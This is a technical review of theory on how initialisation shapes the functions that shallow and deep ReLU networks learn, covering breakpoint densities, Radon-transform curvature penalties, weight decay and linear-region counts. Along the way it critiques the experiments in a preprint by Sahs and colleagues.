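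On the quadratic x²/2, the losses did not clearly differ, at 0.103 ± 0.040 from the default and 0.112 ± 0.025 with even breakpoints. Sahs and colleagues take the contrast with the sine as confirmation because they consider the two functions "two extremes on the spectrum of curvature". But the quadratic bends at least as much as the sine at every point, since its second derivative is 1 everywhere, while that of sin(x) is never larger than 1 in size and is zero at the origin. By their own argument, the quadratic should have gained at least as much from the extra breakpoints.

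The reported losses suggest that the sine in the experiment was not sin(x). The losses must be sums over the 401 grid points, since an average squared error of 4 on the sine would be far worse than outputting zero everywhere. The best straight-line fit leaves a summed squared error of about 10 for sin(x) and about 143 for the quadratic. It would be odd for the same networks to reduce the quadratic's error from 143 to 0.1 but the sine's only from 10 to 4. A sine with several waves on the interval would explain these losses, and would also have strong curvature far from the origin. In that case the experiment supports the prediction, but the published description lacks the detail needed to repeat it.

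The networks were also trained on points spaced 0.01 apart across the interval, so the "test loss" mostly measures how well they fitted the training data. The experiment tests whether training can produce a good fit, and gives little evidence about which of many perfect fits training selects.

Steinwart had already proposed a related remedy in 2019, based on counting the units whose kinks fall outside the data. This experiment has about five such units. On average, half of them are linear across the data and half output zero there. After training, one unit could replace all the linear ones, and the rest could be removed without changing the network's output on the data. An initialisation that places every kink within the data avoids this waste.

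Steinwart's general scheme extends the idea of even breakpoints to layers with many inputs by spreading the units' active and inactive regions more widely across the layer's input data. His larger-scale experiments compare it with He's scheme. This argument for even breakpoints doesn't depend on where the target function curves, so it is easier to apply when that function is unknown.

In wide networks, evenly spread breakpoints can make the trained function easier to predict, because they keep the curvature penalty constant. Jin and Montúfar suggest examining the data first and fitting the penalty to them, but only as an idea for future experiments.

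### How many pieces does gradient descent waste?

For a function of one input, dynamic programming can find the best possible chain of straight pieces without gradient descent. Sahs and colleagues fitted a quadratic with it and with greedy merging, a faster approximate method. Dynamic programming brought the training error close to zero with about 100 pieces, and greedy merging needed slightly more. Gradient descent needed orders of magnitude more pieces for a similar result, and adding pieces sometimes increased its error. Of the gradient descent variants they tried, Adam did best and plain stochastic gradient descent did worst.

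If the breakpoints stay near their random starting positions, part of this inefficiency is predictable. The squared error of the best line across a gap, summed over the data points in it, grows as the fifth power of the gap's length, so a few wide gaps cause most of the error. On the quadratic in the breakpoint experiment, the lowest summed squared error possible with 21 ideally spaced units is about 0.0007. Scattering the breakpoints at random over the interval raises that minimum to about 0.06 on average. The trained networks with evenly spread breakpoints reached 0.11, so random spacing probably accounts for much of their excess error.

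But random spacing can't account for a difference of orders of magnitude in the number of pieces. The error of a well-spaced fit falls as the fourth power of the number of pieces, so when there are many pieces, random positions require only about 3.3 times as many as well-spaced ones. The default initialisation also makes the gaps near ±2 four times wider than an even spread would. Together, the two effects explain a factor of about 13 at most on the interval from −2 to 2. The rest presumably comes from slow training, because gradient descent takes a very long time to correct small errors that alternate from one gap to the next.

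The preprint also tests how often data points are alone in a gap between breakpoints, the "lonely" arrangement that guarantees a perfect fit. The share of such points rose with the number of units per data point for both He initialisation and even breakpoints, as the birthday calculation implies. On one very small task at α = 100, a network with even breakpoints reached nearly zero loss and a He network did not. The preprint attributes the failure to the He network's "lonely partitions". It must mean the opposite, because crowded gaps can prevent a fit when the breakpoints stay fixed.

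### Does a rough start survive training?

Sahs and colleagues tested the prediction that a network that starts rough will end rough. They built each "spiky" initial function by drawing 20 random heights between −2 and 2, joining them with straight lines, and solving for the weights of a 21-unit network that computes exactly this zigzag. They then trained this network and one with a standard initialization on 20 random points from a smooth or simple target. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the test loss, measured on a fine grid, over five runs.

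| Target | Standard start | Spiky start |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 42.95 ± 6.41 | 157.5 ± 60.3 |
| Arctangent | 0.013 ± 0.077 | 2.50 ± 1.26 |
| Sawtooth | 156.9 ± 12.5 | 150.1 ± 61.5 |
| Cubic | 3.61 ± 1.68 | 136.7 ± 124.1 |
| Quadratic | 3.56 ± 4.55 | 150.6 ± 49.0 |
| Exponential | 0.65 ± 0.59 | 181.1 ± 75.4 |

The spiky start did much worse on five of the six targets. For the quadratic and the exponential, the difference is far larger than the variation between runs. For the cubic, the difference is less certain because the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean.

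The sawtooth is not a real counterexample, because twenty random points are too few to determine its shape, and neither initialization could have produced a good fit between those points. The sawtooth has four peaks and ranges from −1 to 1, so a network that outputs zero everywhere would have a summed squared error of about 134, and both networks did worse than that.

The losses after a spiky start are also similar to one another, between 137 and 181 for every target except the arctangent, where the loss is 2.5. We'd expect this similarity for the smooth targets from the theory for fixed breakpoints, because the part of the initial function that survives doesn't depend on the targets. The arctangent row also contains an error. Five nonnegative losses with a mean of 0.013 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.03, but the printed value is 0.077.

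Sahs and colleagues report that both types of network fitted the training data almost perfectly. For the sine, however, the final training losses were 0.94 from the spiky start and 1.02 from the standard one. Over 20 points, these losses imply a typical error of at least 0.2 on a function that ranges between −1 and 1. The two networks fitted about equally well, so the comparison is fair, but the theorem requires both fits to be perfect. The networks were also barely over-parametrised, with 21 units for 20 data points.

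Sahs and colleagues also trained the two networks at different learning rates, dividing the rate by five for the spiky one because its weights were larger. They report similar results with Adam at equal learning rates, so this difference is unlikely to explain the effect.

The bigger limitation is that the spikes were extreme. With spikes about 0.2 apart and heights drawn from ±2, the initial roughness is around 4,000, compared with an average of 4 for a He network. The experiment shows that training doesn't repair a start a thousand times rougher than usual, but it provides little evidence that the ordinary differences between standard initialisations matter much for predictions on new data.

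Sahs and colleagues also varied the initialisation within a more normal range. They used two targets with a jump, one smooth and one sharp, and removed all the data between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained networks of different widths and initial weight variances to convergence, then measured how rough the learned function was inside the gap, averaged over four runs. Roughness fell with width and rose with the variance, and they say both trends confirm the theory.

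The trend with width is weak evidence, because roughness falls as 1/H even if the curve doesn't change. Roughness would have to fall faster than 1/H to show that the curve itself became smoother.

The trend with variance is more informative because the width stays the same, but it may have two causes. Larger input weights make the initial function rougher, which is the effect Sahs and colleagues had in mind. If the spread of the biases is unchanged, larger input weights also move the breakpoints towards the origin, where the gap is centred. With normally distributed weights and biases of equal spread, about 30 per cent of the breakpoints start inside the gap. Doubling the spread of the input weights alone raises that to 50 per cent, so the roughness in the gap would increase even if the total over the whole axis did not.

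## Does the prediction carry over to many inputs and other activation functions?

The one-input theory has been proved to extend to any number of inputs for ReLU networks whose hidden units don't move during training. A similar formula covers other activation functions but requires stricter assumptions about the initial weights. When the hidden units do move, less is known for certain, and under some conditions the initial weights no longer matter.

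### Breakplanes

A hidden unit with D inputs computes v(⟨w, x⟩ + b)₊. Here w is a list of D weights, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of each weight times its input. The unit switches on or off where ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0. This is a line if there are two inputs and a flat plane if there are three, and its general name is the unit's *breakplane*. The 2025 paper by Sahs and colleagues describes each unit by three quantities, where ‖w‖ is the length of w:

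- the direction, ξ = w/‖w‖, which is perpendicular to the breakplane and points to the active side
- the signed distance of the breakplane from the origin, γ = −b/‖w‖
- the delta-slope, μ = v‖w‖, which is the slope on the active side.

With one input, ξ is the orientation s, and this μ is v|w| instead of wv.

For example, suppose w = (3, 4), b = −10 and v = 0.2. The length of w is 5, so ξ = (0.6, 0.8), γ = 2 and μ = 1. The breakplane is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 2, which passes through the point (2, 1). The unit outputs 0 everywhere on the origin's side of this line. On the other side, its output equals the distance from the line, so it outputs 3 at the point (3, 4).

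A sum of such units is a surface made of flat facets. A hundred breakpoints cut a line into 101 intervals, but a hundred lines can cut a plane into 5,051 facets.

### The Radon transform

With one input, the second derivative at x measures how much the units with breakpoints there bend the graph. With several inputs, the usual counterpart is the *Laplacian*, ∇²f, which is the sum of the second derivatives along the D axes. For a single ReLU unit, the Laplacian is zero except on the breakplane, where it is a spike of area μ.

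The trouble is that breakplanes in infinitely many directions can pass through the same point. The Laplacian gives only the sum of their contributions, and separating them requires the *Radon transform*. This takes a function and returns its total over every plane:

R{f}(ξ, γ) = the integral of f over the plane ⟨ξ, x⟩ = γ.

Suppose f is 1 inside a disc of radius 1 and 0 outside. A line at distance γ from the centre crosses the disc along a chord of length 2√(1 − γ²), so the Radon transform is 2 at γ = 0, 1.6 at γ = 0.6 and 0 from γ = 1 outwards, whatever the line's direction. A CT scanner measures the total tissue density along many lines by sending X-rays through a patient, and a computer then reconstructs the density at each point.

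The *dual Radon transform* goes from planes back to points. At each x, it adds up the values of all the planes that pass through x. This alone does not recover f. For the disc, it gives a point at distance 2 from the centre about a quarter of the value at the centre, although f is zero there. Recovering f also requires a filter that strengthens rapid variation and so removes the blur. (Sahs and colleagues call this a low-pass filter at one point, but it is a high-pass filter, as they say later in the paper.)

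Now let m(ξ, γ) be the density of bending in a very wide network, meaning the total delta-slope of the units whose breakplanes lie near (ξ, γ). The Laplacian at x adds m over all the planes through x, so it is the dual Radon transform of m. Inverting that transform recovers m from the function:

m = −R{(−∇²)^((D+1)/2) f} / (2(2π)^(D−1)).

The fractional power multiplies a wave of frequency k by k^(D+1). With one input, each "plane" is a single point and the formula reduces to f″/2, because units facing left and units facing right each contribute half of the bending.

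The inversion can't detect two units that share a breakplane, face opposite ways and have opposite delta-slopes, because they add up to a straight slope, whose Laplacian is zero. Straight slopes therefore need separate treatment, as they did with one input.

### What training penalises

Jin and Montúfar use this inversion to prove a theorem for any number of inputs. They assume that (w, b) and (−w, −b) are equally likely at initialisation. After subtracting a suitable linear function from the targets, training a network of width H ends, with high probability, within order 1/√H of the function g that fits the data and minimises

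∫ (R{(−∇²)^((D+1)/2)(g − f₀)}(ξ, γ))² / ζ(ξ, γ) dξ dγ.

As before, f₀ is the initial function, and ζ is the density of breakplanes at (ξ, γ) times their average ‖w‖². The curvature penalty 1/ζ now depends on a plane's direction and distance rather than a single position.

The 2025 paper has only the breakplane density in the denominator, and presents its ReLU case as reproducing Jin and Montúfar's theorem. The two results agree only if ‖w‖² has the same average on every breakplane. The 2025 paper omits the same factor that Williams and colleagues left out for one input.

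For normally distributed weights and biases, Jin and Montúfar find that ζ is proportional to (σ_b² + σ_w²γ²)^(−(D+3)/2), where D is the number of inputs and γ is the plane's distance from the origin. If σ_b = σ_w, bending along a plane at distance 1 is penalized 4 times as much as bending along a plane through the origin when there is one input, 5.7 times as much with two inputs, and 91 times as much with ten.

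The penalty is constant over the data if w has length 1 and a uniformly random direction, and b is uniform over a range that reaches at least as far as the most distant data point. Jin and Montúfar prove that the solution then has a closed form:

f₀(x) + Σ λₙ‖x − xₙ‖³ + ⟨u, x⟩ + c.

This is a *polyharmonic spline*. The coefficients λₙ must sum to zero, and so must the products λₙxₙ. Together with the N data points, these conditions give N + D + 1 linear equations, which a computer can solve directly. With one input, the formula gives the natural cubic spline. For example, the arch through the tent data is 1.5 − ¼(|x − 1|³ + |x + 1|³ − 2|x|³).

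A version of the tent data with two inputs has y = 1 at the origin and y = 0 at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). From a flat start, solving the equations gives

1.707 − 0.177(Σ‖x − xₙ‖³ − 4‖x‖³),

with the sum over the four outer points. The prediction is 0.683 at (0.5, 0), close to the 0.688 of the one-input arch at x = 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.435.

Gaussian initialisations also allow an exact calculation, through the kernel. Let ℓ and ℓ′ be the lengths of the lists (x, 1) and (x′, 1), and θ the angle between them. If weights and biases have the same standard deviation σ, then

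K(x, x′) = (σ²/2π) ℓℓ′ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

For the five points, this predicts 0.639 at (0.5, 0), where the one-input prediction was 0.641. In this example, the extra input hardly changes the profile along an axis.

Jin and Montúfar tested the theorem on networks with two inputs and widths from 10 to 2,560. They drew w from the unit circle and b uniformly between −2 and 2, and the largest error again fell as 1/√H. For general initialisations, they found the Radon form of the problem hard to solve numerically, so they solved the equivalent problem for the weights.

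### From planes to frequencies

The Radon formula gives little sense of what the favoured functions look like. Sahs and colleagues translate it into frequencies.

A *Fourier transform* writes a function as a sum of waves, each with a direction and a frequency k. If we add up a wave's values over a plane, its peaks and troughs cancel unless the plane is parallel to the crests. The totals R{f} over all planes perpendicular to ξ therefore keep only the waves that travel along ξ. It follows that the Fourier transform of R{f} along ξ equals the Fourier transform of f along ξ, which is the *central slice theorem*.

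Suppose, for the moment, that breakplanes are equally dense in every direction and at every distance. The quantity that training minimises is then proportional to

∫ k^(D−1) ρ(k) |f̂(**k**)|² d**k**,

where f̂(**k**) is the strength of the wave with direction and frequency **k**, and k is the length of **k**. The factor k^(D−1) comes from the Radon inversion. The factor ρ(k) is 1/|φ̂(k)|², where φ̂ is the Fourier transform of the activation function φ. An activation function that contains little of some frequency makes that frequency expensive, because the output weights have to be large to produce it.

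For the ReLU, ρ(k) = k⁴, so a wave's total penalty is k^(D+3). With one input, this is k⁴, which is equivalent to penalizing the integral of the squared second derivative. The table compares ρ for several activation functions, with their sharpness parameters set to 1.

| Activation function | ρ(k) | Increase from k = 1 to k = 2 | Increase from k = 2 to k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (0, then 1) | k² | 4× | 4× |
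| ReLU | k⁴ | 16× | 16× |
| Squared ReLU | k⁶ | 64× | 64× |
| Gaussian bump | exp(k²) | 20× | 160,000× |
| Logistic (a smooth step) | sinh²(πk)/π² | 540× | 290,000× |
| Softplus (a smooth ReLU) | k² sinh²(πk)/π² | 2,100× | 1,100,000× |

Softplus, which rounds off the ReLU's corner, has nearly the same penalty as the ReLU at low frequencies, but its penalty grows exponentially at high frequencies. One can also start from a desired penalty and find an activation function that produces it. More than one function can work, because the penalty determines only the magnitude of φ̂ at each frequency. For example, the step function and a logarithm of |z| both give a penalty proportional to k².

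The derivation assumes a flat start, a perfect fit and a hidden layer that doesn't train. For most activation functions, it also requires every unit to have ‖w‖ = 1. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change its shape, but a logistic unit with larger weights has a sharper step and therefore a different ρ. Ordinary random initialisations mix units with different ‖w‖, and the paper has no formula for the mixture. Jin and Montúfar have a theorem for activation functions other than the ReLU, but it covers only one input and functions such as the squared ReLU, where scaling the input only scales the output.

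The assumption of equally dense breakplanes is harder to satisfy, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range. This doesn't affect the prediction for the ReLU, because a polyharmonic spline has zero bending along planes beyond the data, so no breakplanes are needed there. For other activation functions, the frequency formula is an idealisation without a comparable proof.

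### Does the penalty rule out spikes?

A network could fit its data with a narrow spike at each point and output zero everywhere else. Sahs and colleagues call this a "bed of nails" and ask whether the penalty discourages it. Shrinking a spike to a fraction ε of its width changes its penalty in proportion to ε · ρ(k/ε). For the ReLU this grows as 1/ε³, so a spike one-tenth as wide has a penalty a thousand times larger, regardless of the number of inputs.

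If training minimised only the integral of f², the penalty on a spike would instead shrink as ε^D, so it would get smaller with every added input. The factor k^(D−1) prevents this, provided the activation function also makes ρ(k) grow faster than k. The paper prints this condition the wrong way round, but the step and the ReLU both satisfy the correct version. The condition guarantees that spikes are heavily penalised, which is much weaker than guaranteeing accurate predictions between data points.

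### Simulations with a frozen hidden layer

In their first experiment, Sahs and colleagues drew 20 random points from a cube with sides of length 4 and trained networks to predict the third coordinate from the other two. The networks had 20,000 hidden units and ‖w‖ = 1. Only the output weights were trained, starting from zero. They then used a separate optimisation program to compute the solution with the same training error that was nearest to the start.

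The average gap between the predicted and trained functions was 5.5 per cent of the trained function's maximum for the ReLU, and ranged from 1.0 to 7.1 per cent across 16 activation functions. The experiment used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, which may well account for much of the gap. The hidden layer was frozen, so the experiment tests whether training finds the nearest solution, but not whether breakplanes stay still or the frequency formula is right.

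Direct calculation with the optimisation program was sometimes far quicker than training. For a ReLU raised to the power 3.5, the program took two seconds and training took 72 minutes. For a step function, the program was slower, taking 41 seconds while training took less than half a second.

The second experiment used the optimisation program alone to fit five targets with two inputs. The table shows the test errors for four of the activation functions.

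| Activation function | Sum of six waves | Circular wave | Hole with a sharp edge | Waves of changing frequency | Pointed bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.59 | 0.0091 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| ReLU | 0.20 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 0.0090 | 0.0005 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.046 | 0.0012 | 0.023 | 0.0074 | 0.0023 |
| Logistic | 0.0175 | 0.000025 | 5.9 | 0.077 | 2,830 |

In the experiments by Sahs and colleagues, the best penalty on high frequencies depended on the target, as one would expect if the frequency formula is right. They conclude that stronger penalties generally gave worse test results, but the logistic function did best of the activation functions tested on the first two targets, which are smooth. It failed badly on the sharp edge and the pointed bumps, which contain many high frequencies. Some of these failures may also be numerical, because the program could not reach the intended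 training error on those two targets.

### How thinly random breakplanes cover the space

The formulas for a fixed hidden layer remain easy to evaluate with many inputs. A kernel prediction requires solving N equations, and a polyharmonic spline requires N + D + 1. But a network of realistic width has fewer useful breakplanes when there are many inputs.

If a target consists of waves that travel in one direction, breakplanes parallel to the crests are the most useful for building it. The table gives the number of breakplanes that start within 20 degrees of parallel in a network of 1,000 units with random directions. It also gives the distance from the origin within which half of all breakplanes lie when the weights and biases are normally distributed with equal spread.

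| Inputs | Breakplanes within 20° of parallel, out of 1,000 | Half of all breakplanes lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 222 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.22 |

With ten inputs, a network needs about 57,000 units to have even one such breakplane on average. Sahs and colleagues conclude that the required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their argument is heuristic and concerns fast waves in particular directions. Slowly varying functions don't need aligned breakplanes, because many units at other angles can combine to represent them. The error in Jin and Montúfar's prediction also falls as 1/√H for any number of inputs, although the constant in front may grow. A network can therefore be close to its predicted function even when that function approximates the target poorly.

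Breakplanes also lie closer to the origin when there are more inputs, because ‖w‖ grows relative to the bias. In a default PyTorch layer with 784 inputs (a 28×28 image), nearly all breakplanes pass within about 0.06 of the origin. Inputs that are not centred on zero can then leave many units permanently on or off.

### Penalising weights gives a different bias

Some of the same mathematics appears in work on *weight decay*, the common practice of adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Weight decay leads to a different bias.

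For one unit, v² + ‖w‖² is at least 2|v|‖w‖ = 2|μ|, and rescaling the unit can always reach that minimum. Penalising the squared weights therefore amounts to penalising the sum of the absolute delta-slopes. Savarese and colleagues showed in 2019 that this penalty becomes the integral of |f″(x)| for a network with one input, unlimited width and unpenalised biases.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended this to several inputs. They measure a function f by the integral of the absolute value of R{(−∇²)^((D+1)/2) f}, the same transform that Jin and Montúfar square, where D is the number of inputs. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains that an infinitely wide network can represent f exactly if this integral is finite. Ongie and colleagues prove that it is finite for every function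 with more than D + 1 integrable derivatives, so the guarantee requires smoother functions as D grows.

A weight penalty depends on the total absolute change in slope, however that change is distributed. The total is 2 along the tent and 3 along the arch, so the penalty favours the tent. Training with fixed breakpoints from a flat start instead minimises squared bending, which is lower for the arch because its bending is spread over many units rather than concentrated in a few.

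The initial weights set ζ and f₀ in Jin and Montúfar's formula, but they don't appear in the cost that Ongie and colleagues derive. Weight decay removes the part of the initial function that training would otherwise leave in place. With fixed breakplanes and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared output weights, that part shrinks as e^(−λt). A prediction from the initial weights therefore applies to training without weight decay, or to training that stops before the decay has much effect.

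### When breakplanes move

The quantity v² − ‖w‖² − b² stays constant under gradient flow with any number of inputs, and a strongly positive value again leads to movement. With one input, an attracting data point can hold a breakpoint in place, but a breakplane, the equivalent for several inputs, has more freedom to move.

With two inputs, a breakline held by an attracting data point must pass through that point but can still rotate about it. It may rotate until it meets a second attracting point, which fixes it completely. With D inputs, fixing a breakplane takes D such points. (The 2025 paper gives D − 1 in one place, which contradicts its own examples.) For images with 784 pixels, this would require 784 attracting images at once, so breakplanes in such networks can probably still move in many ways.

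Away from the data points, all breakplanes follow the same velocity field, scaled for each unit by −μ/‖w‖². Among units that are active on the same data, the field turns each one towards the direction in which those data correlate most strongly with the remaining errors. Neighbouring units with the same sign of μ therefore converge into clusters. That direction shifts as the errors shrink, and the units slow down, so the clusters usually end up spread out. Sahs and colleagues expect the same pattern for smooth activation functions, with looser clusters.

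They also argue that ordinary training confines breakplanes wherever a simplified flow that adjusts ξ, γ and μ directly would confine them. The earlier one-input example with residuals of 1 and −0.5 shows that this claim is too strong.

To look for clusters in a larger problem, they trained networks with 200 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained for ten epochs of 25 steps each. For many activation functions, breakplanes moved most in the early steps and quickly formed clusters.

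In a follow-up, they froze the hidden layer after two epochs, or 50 steps, and continued to train the output weights. Test loss hardly changed for most activation functions, and it fell sharply for the ReLU raised to the power 3.5. This suggests that a calculation with fixed breakplanes could work for the rest of training if it started from the positions at step 50. The experiment didn't test whether the original positions would also work, because it had no run with the hidden layer frozen from the start.

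### When training forgets where it started

The strongest result against prediction from initial weights comes from *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, July 2026). The paper studies networks that average their hidden units instead of adding them, so the breakplanes keep moving however wide the network is. Training uses random data points, weight decay and a little Gaussian noise added to every weight at every step.

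Earlier work showed that the distribution of weights in an infinitely wide network of this kind settles into a unique final state if the units are smooth and bounded. Liang and colleagues approximate the ReLU with such units and let the approximation become exact as the noise goes to zero. They prove that any limiting function consists of flat pieces that meet along at most 2P − 1 breakplanes, where P is the number of ways a plane can divide the training inputs into two groups. For nine training inputs in general position in two dimensions, P is 37, so the bound is 73.

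Under a further assumption about how the weights converge, the hidden units provably line up in at most 2P − 1 groups, each active on a different set of data points. This is called *effective width collapse* because a network with one unit per group could compute the same function.

The starting distribution hardly matters, as long as it has a density and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The noise lets units escape their starting points, and training reaches the same final state from every such distribution. For training of this kind, the data, the weight decay and the noise determine the final function, and the initial weights can affect only how training reaches it.

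The final function can also differ from every spline discussed so far. Suppose a network with one input is trained on two points, y = 2 at x = −10 and at x = 10. The linear and natural cubic splines are both constant at 2. By Liang and colleagues' result, the final function has kinks at −0.1 and 0.1, and its output between them is about a fiftieth of its value at the data. Their weight decay includes biases, and their network has no separate offset. The squared weights must therefore total at least 4 to produce a constant of 2, but only about 0.8 to fit the data with two sloping units, one for each point.

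The theorem assumes that the width goes to infinity first, then the training time, and that the noise goes to zero last. It also assumes that weight decay stays above zero. It gives no rate, so it can't be used to estimate how long a real network would have to train before its initial weights stopped mattering. The bound also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 1,000 points in general position with ten inputs, it exceeds 10²³, far more than the number of units in any network.

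The main experiment by Liang and colleagues does not test whether the initial weights matter. They trained 1,000 units on nine points with two inputs for two million steps, and the units that had not shrunk to almost nothing lined up in groups less than 0.05 degrees across. But the run used no Gaussian noise, and its initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the early alignment that Maennel and colleagues described could also explain the groups. Runs with Gaussian noise from several larger initialisations would show whether training also removes the influence of the initial weights in networks of practical size.

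## What breaks when more layers are added?

All the one-layer calculations start from β = −b/w, which gives each hidden unit one breakpoint, determined by its own weight and bias. This formula fails for a second hidden layer because its units receive piecewise linear functions of x instead of x itself. For deeper networks, the calculations give averages instead of exact densities, and the trained function can be predicted exactly only when the network is very wide.

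### A network with two hidden layers, worked by hand

Let the first layer have two units, h₁ = (x + 1)₊ and h₂ = (x)₊. The second layer has three units, A, B and C, which all receive h₁ − 2h₂ and differ only in their biases. The sum h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and falls with slope −1 for all x > 0. A second-layer unit switches on or off wherever this sum plus its bias crosses zero.

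| Unit | Bias | Switches at | First-layer bends it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | at 0 |
| B | −1.5 | nowhere | none |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | at −1 and 0 |

With the output 2A + B − C, the graph is a W with flat ends, and it bends at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The network has five units and five breakpoints, but they don't match up one to one.

The first step of the shallow derivation fails here. The change of variables that Sahs and colleagues use requires each set of weights to correspond to exactly one breakpoint, but unit A has two and unit B has none.

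Adding layers also makes the breakpoints of different units dependent on each other. Suppose the bias of h₂ changes from 0 to −1, so that h₂ bends at x = 1, while all second-layer weights stay the same. A's right-hand breakpoint moves from 0.5 to 2.5, C's moves from 1.5 to 3.5, and B gains two, at 0.5 and 1.5. In a shallow network, each unit is drawn separately, so the density for one unit describes the whole network. This no longer holds for second-layer units, because they all share the same first layer.

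Adding layers also changes the formula for the size of a bend. In general, the change in slope is now the product of the weights along each active path, summed over those paths. For example, h₂ switches on at x = 0 with slope 1. It reaches the output through A, with weights −2 and 2, and through C, with weights −2 and −1, so the slope changes by (−2)(2) + (−2)(−1) = −2. The path through B adds nothing because B is off. The Laplace distribution of the shallow delta-slopes came from a product of exactly two weights, so it no longer applies.

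The linear regression fails for a related reason. In a shallow network, training can change the delta-slopes through the output weights without moving the breakpoints. In this deeper network, changing the h₂-to-A weight from −2 to −3 makes the bend at 0 sharper, but it also moves A's right-hand breakpoint from 0.5 to 0.25. Only the output weights can still change slopes without moving breakpoints.

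The rescaling by α does survive, and it works for units in any layer.

### How many breakpoints does a random deep network have?

The average number of breakpoints can still be calculated. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove a formula for it. For a ReLU network with one input, the expected number of breakpoints in an interval I is

Σ ∫ E[ |s′(x)| · ρ(s(x)) · open(x) ] dx,

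with the integral taken over I and the sum over all hidden units. Here s(x) is the weighted sum that a unit receives before its bias is added, and ρ is the density of the bias, which is symmetric about zero in the standard schemes. The factor open(x) is 1 if some path of active units leads from the unit to the output, and 0 otherwise.

The formula follows from the fact that a unit switches where its bias cancels s(x). As x moves by a small amount dx, s changes by |s′(x)|dx, so the probability that the bias cancels s within that interval is ρ(s(x))|s′(x)|dx. For one hidden layer with normal weights and biases, s(x) is wx and the formula reduces to the Cauchy density.

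The theorem assumes that the weights have a joint density and that the biases have one conditional on all the weights. Biases of exactly zero and input weights of exactly ±1 violate these assumptions. The formula also holds during training if the assumptions still hold, but it is hard to use then because the distributions of s and s′ are known only at initialization.

We can evaluate the formula exactly for very wide layers under He's scheme, with normal biases of standard deviation σ_b in every layer. In that limit s(x) is normally distributed. Each layer passes on the variance of the one before and adds σ_b², while the slope of s keeps the variance σ_w² of the first-layer weights. The breakpoints of a unit in layer l then have density

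√l σ_bσ_w / (π(lσ_b² + σ_w²x²)).

This is again a Cauchy distribution, with a scale √l times that of the first layer. It integrates to 1, so a unit in any layer has one breakpoint on average, as the five units above did.

*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* proves that, with He scaling, nonzero biases and unlimited width, the expected number of straight pieces for the whole network is the total number of units plus one, apart from a lower-order term. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's measurements along lines through the origin in untrained networks built for MNIST images, where the ratio of pieces to units was close to 1 for every architecture.

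At finite width, Hanin and Rolnick show that the average number of breakpoints per unit length lies between two constant multiples of the number of neurons. The constant in the upper bound contains a factor exp(C Σ 1/nⱼ), where nⱼ is the width of layer j. For d layers of width n, the sum is d/n, so this factor is large only when depth is large compared with width.

These averages are far below what deep networks can achieve. Hanin and Rolnick cite a construction by Telgarsky that makes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, so 34 units can produce 1,024 teeth, while a shallow network would need about 2,000 units. But random weights almost never produce such a function. The construction depends on precise weights, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to them removes most of the teeth.

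With several inputs, deep and shallow networks with the same number of units still have similar numbers of regions at initialisation. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* finds about N²/2 regions on a two-dimensional slice through the input space, where N is the total number of units. N random lines divide a plane into roughly the same number of regions. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the shallow networks had slightly more regions than the deep ones.

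The Cauchy formula suggests one reason a shallow network could have more pieces near the data than a deep one. If σ_b = σ_w, the share of breakpoints between −1 and 1 is 50 per cent in the first layer, 39 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. Three layers of 100 units therefore put about 122 breakpoints there, compared with 150 for one layer of 300.

*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) calls Hanin and Rolnick's result "rather disappointing" and proposes a different initialisation that produces exponentially many pieces. The low counts therefore come from the standard random distributions, not from depth itself.

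### What did Sahs and colleagues measure?

Sahs and colleagues initialised ReLU networks of several depths under what they call He initialisation, and plotted the breakpoints and delta-slopes of a three-layer network. The breakpoints again gathered near the origin. The variance of the delta-slopes fell as depth increased, and they concluded that deeper networks start out even flatter. They say their theory matches these experiments well, but they prove the densities only for networks with one hidden layer, and the plot includes no widths or summary statistics.

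The first finding agrees with the formula for wide networks, in which the breakpoints stay centred on the origin but spread out somewhat in later layers.

The second is harder to reconcile with He initialization. The slope change at a breakpoint is the slope of the unit's input times the unit's effect on the output. In a wide He-initialized network with n units in every hidden layer, the squares of these two factors average 2 and 2/n, so the mean squared slope change is 4/n in every layer, however many layers there are.

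The slope of the whole function doesn't shrink either. Its variance is 2 at every input and depth, so a typical slope is about 1.4, as in the shallow case. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2022) examines a similar question, which is how long a curve the output traces when the input moves along a curve of length 1. For one input and one output under He's scheme, the average length is at most √2 at any depth because the slope's variance is constant.

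Deeper He networks start out less smooth by the roughness measure. Each hidden layer adds 4 to the mean roughness, so three layers give 12. The function doesn't get steeper, though, because many of the extra bends cancel out, as in unit A, which is flat on both sides of its peak.

PyTorch's default initialisation would produce the reported drop. Its weights have a sixth of He's variance, so each added layer divides the variance of the slope by six, and a typical slope falls from 0.24 with one hidden layer to 0.10 with two and 0.04 with three. The preprint mislabels this default as He initialisation, which may explain the result. If so, the flattening comes from the size of the weights and would disappear under He's actual variances.

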